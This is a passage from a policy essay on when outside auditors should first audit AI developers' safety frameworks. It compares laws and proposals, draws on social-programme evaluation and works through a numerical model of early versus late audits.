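The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led a more ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence readers can place in them. At the first, AAL-1, auditors examine an AI system for a limited time. At the fourth, AAL-4, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

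An auditor could do an AAL-1 audit soon after a framework appears, as long as there is a system to examine. With continuous auditing, the auditor can start on publication day and watch the record build up instead of waiting for it. This also makes it harder for staff to tidy up the files before an inspection.

Continuous auditing should help the auditor miss fewer failures, although it would not make releases or rare events more common. If closer access let the auditor notice every failure rather than half, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record would be half as high, with no need to wait for another release.

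The assurance levels could also make up for the laws' lack of rules on operating periods. In the reports that Illinois will publish, an auditor could use the phrase "substantially complied" after three weeks with a developer or after eleven months. The law does require each report to describe its methods and the information the auditor reviewed. If auditors added an assurance level and the dates of the records they examined, readers could see how much evidence supported the finding.

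### The dates side by side

In the table, "gap" means the time between the start of the framework duty and the start of the audit duty. The time a framework actually operates before its first audit report can differ from the gap, because a developer can adopt its framework early or receive the auditor's report late.

| Law, code or proposal | Status | Framework required | First audit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
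| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | From 1 January 2025, before training a covered model | Auditor hired yearly from 1 January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | Audit dropped before passage | When the law took effect | The same day, or 90 days after qualifying if later | None for existing large developers |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Audit dropped before passage | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2030 | 4 years |
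| California SB 53, as enacted | In force | 1 January 2026 | None required | – |
| New York RAISE Act, as enacted | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | None required | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Auditor hired yearly from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | None for existing large developers; 90 days for later ones |
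| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | Before the model goes on the market | Company's own assessment within 12 months of that date | Up to about 1 year |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Within 1 year of enactment, or 90 days of qualifying if later | Auditor hired by the same deadline | None |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | No date | No date | – |

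## Should the first audit come early or wait?

In American bills, the time between a framework and its first audit has ranged from zero to four years. Evaluators of social programmes, such as job training and school reform, have long argued over whether to evaluate early or wait. One rule, which they often attribute to Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who shaped their field, is not to evaluate a programme until the people running it are proud of it.

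The rule makes sense for anything new. In the first months, staff are still learning their jobs and changing procedures, so an evaluator would mostly record problems that will soon be gone. The Brookings Institution's *Learning What Works* (1998) reports that several participants at a symposium the year before held a similar view. They thought evaluation was worth the money only if a programme had clear goals, a theory of how to reach them, and enough scale and intensity to have a reasonable chance of success.

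If an audit waits until the people running a programme are proud of it, they control when it happens. A company with a bad framework could put off the audit forever, and readers would see audits only of frameworks whose owners expected them to pass. Campbell (1991) explains in *Methods for the Experimenting Society* why managers might stall. Measurements used to judge a programme can also be used to judge the people in charge of it. Supporters of a new programme also tend to exaggerate how certain it is to work, because otherwise nobody would adopt it, and an honest evaluation then threatens them. An AI company that has told legislators its framework will keep its models safe is in the same position.

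Campbell also warned against using the demand for rigorous evaluation as a reason to postpone a new programme. By that reasoning, a company shouldn't wait until a framework can be audited before introducing it, but the warning doesn't settle how soon the audit should follow.

Urban et al. (2014) propose changing the kind of evaluation as a programme develops. While the programme is new, evaluators watch how staff carry it out and report back quickly, using methods as simple as observation. Once it is stable, they use controlled comparisons, which can show whether the programme caused an improvement. For a safety framework, this would mean starting with a design review and an implementation check, and delaying the operating audit until there are records to examine.

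An outsider can check stability more easily than pride. Under the definition in Urban et al., a stable programme has written procedures, has run at least several times with some success, and could continue without the people who started it. An auditor could ask whether the release check would still happen if the engineer who designed it resigned. Different parts of one framework would pass this test at different times. A daily review of access logs might be stable within a month, while the response to a crossed capability threshold might still be untried after three years.

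### Is it fair to audit a first draft?

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares a new framework to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from its use. Nobody has accident statistics for AI systems that don't exist yet, and he thinks mature risk management could take decades to develop, as it did in other industries. A company that waited for rigorous rules might have none when its models became dangerous. He would rather companies publish an imperfect framework, try it and fix what goes wrong.

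AI companies described their first frameworks as provisional. OpenAI labeled its framework "Beta" and called its risk thresholds speculative. In early 2024, Google DeepMind released a framework that it called exploratory and aimed to implement fully by early 2025. An auditor who arrived in the first week and reported that much of the framework was missing would only have repeated what the company had already announced.

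Karnofsky suggests that critics should pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. An early audit can help with the open questions. The first auditor can list them on publication day, including any the company left out, and the next auditor can check which ones the company has answered. The number of revisions is a worse guide, because a company can also revise its framework to weaken it.

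His argument is also compatible with compulsory audits. The article, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, suggests that legislators could require third-party audits and leave the details to the companies. Changing a law takes a new political fight, so a bad requirement may be hard to remove, which is a good reason to keep a detailed checklist out of a statute. But a company that controls all the details can choose what the auditor sees, so the law should at least fix the date, the operating period and the auditor's access to records.

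Karnofsky had a personal interest in how people judged these frameworks. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and he has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) disputes that AI companies have to work so much out for themselves, arguing that they can learn a lot from cybersecurity, finance and environmental protection even if AI's risks are partly unique. An auditor can hold a first draft to lessons other industries have already learned, such as naming the person who makes each decision, and be more patient about problems nobody has solved.

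### Frameworks rarely stand still for a year

Waiting for a framework to settle down makes little sense if it keeps changing. The dates in Anthropic's changelog and the start date of version 3.4 show how long each version of its policy lasted.

| Version | Date | Days until replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 |
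| 3.0 to 3.3 | From 24 February 2026 | 134 in total, an average of 34 each |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | – |

An auditor who insisted on a full year of records under each version could have started auditing Anthropic's first version in September 2024, less than a month before Anthropic replaced it. None of the next seven versions lasted a year. Google DeepMind was on version 3.0 by October 2025, so its first two versions lasted less than a year on average.

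The auditor can avoid this problem by tracking controls from one version to the next. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in version 3.0 as similar to those in the previous policy. It also promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, including automated filters, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. The new filters must be at least as robust as the first ones. An auditor could test this by running the same attacks on both, if the company has kept a working copy of the old filters.

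For each control, the auditor needs to know when the company last changed the promise and when staff last changed the procedure, because the two dates can be far apart. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, so an evaluation that came four months after the previous one was no longer a breach. But if the team kept using the same tests, its older evaluations were still good evidence of how well it ran them. A company can also leave a promise unchanged for two years while replacing the software used to carry it out.

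Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 only moved some of the commitments, and staff may have carried on as before. An auditor who looked only at wording would have missed this and discarded most of the earlier records. Checking what actually changed takes work, but much less time than waiting for another year of records.

### What happens if a company passes or fails too early?

An early pass may reassure people more than it should. Suppose 100 companies publish frameworks, 30 of which have a serious defect, and early audits find half of the defects and raise no false alarms. The auditors would fail 15 companies and pass 85, and 15 of those 85 would still have a serious defect. A company that passed would therefore have an 18% chance of a serious defect, down from 30% before the audit. That is useful, but a customer or a minister who reads "independently audited" will probably assume the chance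 is much lower than 18%.

Passing an audit can also discourage a company from making changes. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* reports that organisations running social programmes are often reluctant to adjust them once someone has certified them as "evidence-based". The same reluctance could be dangerous at an AI developer, because safeguards that suited last year's model may not suit the next one.

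An early audit can avoid much of this if the auditor reports on each commitment, says which ones are untested and gives the report an expiry date. The auditor should also assess the company's conclusion separately from its reasoning, as METR did in May 2026 when it accepted Anthropic's view of a risk but not the argument for it. A company could still quote the one favourable sentence in a press release, so the full report should be public.

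The opposite danger is that an early failure could teach companies to promise less. A company that promises to evaluate every model fails if it misses one, while a rival with vaguer wording can miss three and pass. Both companies will see this if auditors publish the results side by side. Lisbeth Schorr of Harvard similarly warned at the Brookings symposium that sponsors of social programmes may avoid worthwhile experiments if they worry about making a programme easy to evaluate.

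Anthropic has already loosened promises that it found hard to keep, such as its testing interval, even though no outside auditor had failed it. Version 3.0 also moved many of its plans into a safety roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. An auditor could check this by looking at whether the team was on course to meet each goal when the company lowered it.

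It also helps to report on each commitment separately. Gary Burtless, an economist at Brookings, told the symposium that in evaluations of job-training programmes, cheap help with looking for a job produced better results than the expensive components. When the government cut spending on disadvantaged people in the 1980s, it increased the money for job-search help, according to the Brookings Institution report. A single verdict on the whole programme might have ended the job-search help, which was its best part. Likewise, an auditor who finds that a company missed its evaluation schedule can also report that its security is good and that the schedule was stricter than any other company's.

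### Could anyone do the audits?

In an online exchange about Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision, an Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no third party able to audit how well the company followed its policy. A critic replied that Anthropic could promise METR earlier and better access to its models and let it publish what it found. Someone from METR responded that METR was short of staff and couldn't promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice, but that it saw the companies' reluctance to share access and information as the bigger obstacle. This was especially so for lighter work, such as commenting on a draft policy, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or placing one employee inside a company to observe.

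By late 2026, there were more outside assessors, including the four organisations working with OpenAI. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

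Independent reviewers may now be harder to find than willing ones. Anthropic wants reviewers for its risk reports who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. The field is so small that these conditions rule out many of the most knowledgeable people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and can almost dictate terms to them. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

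The shortage of auditors still limits how quickly frameworks can be audited. METR's first review of an Anthropic report took 69 days. At that pace, a single team reviewing the twelve developers with frameworks one after another would need more than two years, and most of the frameworks would have changed by then.

The shortage of auditors is a better reason to choose the work carefully than to postpone all of it. A design review needs a few experts and a document, so it takes much less of auditors' time than an audit of a year's logs. Auditors could start with the developers of the most capable models. Waiting would help only if more people trained as auditors in the meantime, and few will do so before there are auditing jobs.

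Early audits also take up the company's time. In the first months, the people who can explain a new test to an auditor are often still building it. Frequent audits could leave them less time to improve their methods, as Anthropic's three-month testing schedule did. The first audit should therefore be short, and the auditor should use the company's existing documents where possible.

### What a year's delay can cost

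Before the first release that depends on a control against irreversible harm, someone outside the company should check the control's design and run a drill, much as nuclear plants have a review before start-up. A developer with six releases a year would release six models before an audit at month 12. If a thief copied the weights of one of them, no later audit could get them back. The same is true of weights the company publishes itself. A year of records would not replace the early check, because six clean releases would still be consistent with a control that fails one time in three.

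Many defects are also easy to fix on the first day. Anthropic required a "6x" safety buffer that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish. It could have fixed this in September 2023 by rewriting a paragraph, but the requirement stood for 392 days.

Social programmes have had similar gaps. Schorr described a city-wide effort in Savannah, Georgia, to help young people. Repeat teenage pregnancies were falling and newborns' health was improving, but school results were not getting better. The likely reason is that the programme included nothing to improve classroom teaching, a gap that a reader could have spotted before it began by comparing its plan with its goals.

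An early audit also gives later auditors something to compare with. Suppose that in a drill at month 12, a warning about a dangerous model takes two hours to reach an executive. If it took nine hours in the first month, the company has improved, but if it took twenty minutes, something has gone wrong. An auditor who first arrives at month 12 can't tell whether the company has improved. But a baseline doesn't explain why the result changed. Larry Orr, an evaluator at the research firm Abt Associates, pointed out at the symposium that a city's schools might appear to improve because different families had moved in. Similarly, a developer might record fewer attempts to misuse its model because it had fewer users.

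An early auditor can also make sure that a company keeps the evidence later audits will need. As part of its plan for models that can automate research, Anthropic intends to collect and keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities". An auditor could ask at the start which activities count as critical, how long the company will keep the logs, and whether the people who appear in them can delete anything. If the company deletes logs after 90 days, an auditor who first asks at month 12 will be able to read only about the last three months of them.

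### A worked comparison

The choice between an early and a late audit depends partly on how many defects each would find. Suppose a framework has a 30% chance of starting with one serious defect, and we follow it for 24 months. If the defect exists, an audit at the start finds it half the time. An audit at month 12 has records to examine and finds it 90% of the time. The company immediately repairs whatever the auditors find.

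Without an audit, the expected time with the defect is 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 months. The other schedules work out as follows:

- **Early audit only:** half of the defects remain for the full 24 months, so the result is 0.3 × 0.5 × 24 = 3.6 months.
- **Late audit only:** every defect lasts 12 months, and one in ten lasts another 12, so the result is 0.3 × (12 + 0.1 × 12) = 3.96 months.
- **Both:** the late audit has to deal only with the half that the early one missed, so the result is 0.5 × 3.96 = 1.98 months.

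The early audit is better than the late one here, even though it misses five times as many defects, because the defects it finds are removed a year sooner. The two audits are equally good when 24 × (1 − *d*) = 13.2, where *d* is the early audit's chance of finding a defect. This gives *d* = 0.45, so the early audit on its own is better if it finds more than 45% of defects. The 30% doesn't affect this comparison, since it multiplies both sides. The figure for doing both audits is slightly optimistic, because a defect that one auditor missed may be harder than average for the next to find.

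The result depends heavily on assuming the defect exists from the first day. Some defects appear only with use, for example when staff get busy and start signing evaluation reports without reading them. The last column below shows the result if the defect arises at month 6 instead and everything else stays the same.

| Audits | Defect present from day one | Defect arises at month 6 |
|---|---|---|
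| None | 7.2 months | 5.4 months |
| Early only | 3.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Late only | 3.96 months | 2.16 months |
| Both | 1.98 months | 2.16 months |

An early audit can't find a defect that doesn't exist yet. If some defects are present from the first day and others appear later, an early audit alone is better than a late one alone only when more than 90% are present from the first day. That seems unlikely for a safety framework. Of the four shortfalls that Anthropic found in its framework's first year, a good design review might have prevented two. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but if half of all defects are present from the start, the expected time with a defect is 4.5 months with only the early audit, 3.06 with only the late one and 2.07 with both.

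On those numbers, a regulator who could afford only one audit should wait. Adding an early audit would save about one more month. That is probably worthwhile if the early audit is a short design review, but it may not be if it costs as much as the later one. The calculation counts every month equally, but if the company's models become much more dangerous in the second year, defects that remain then matter more, which makes the late audit more valuable.

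The early audit could do harm if people took a pass as a reason to cancel the later one. The expected time with a defect would then be 4.5 months, compared with 3.06 months with only the later audit. A regulator can guard against this by setting the date of the second audit before anyone sees the result of the first.
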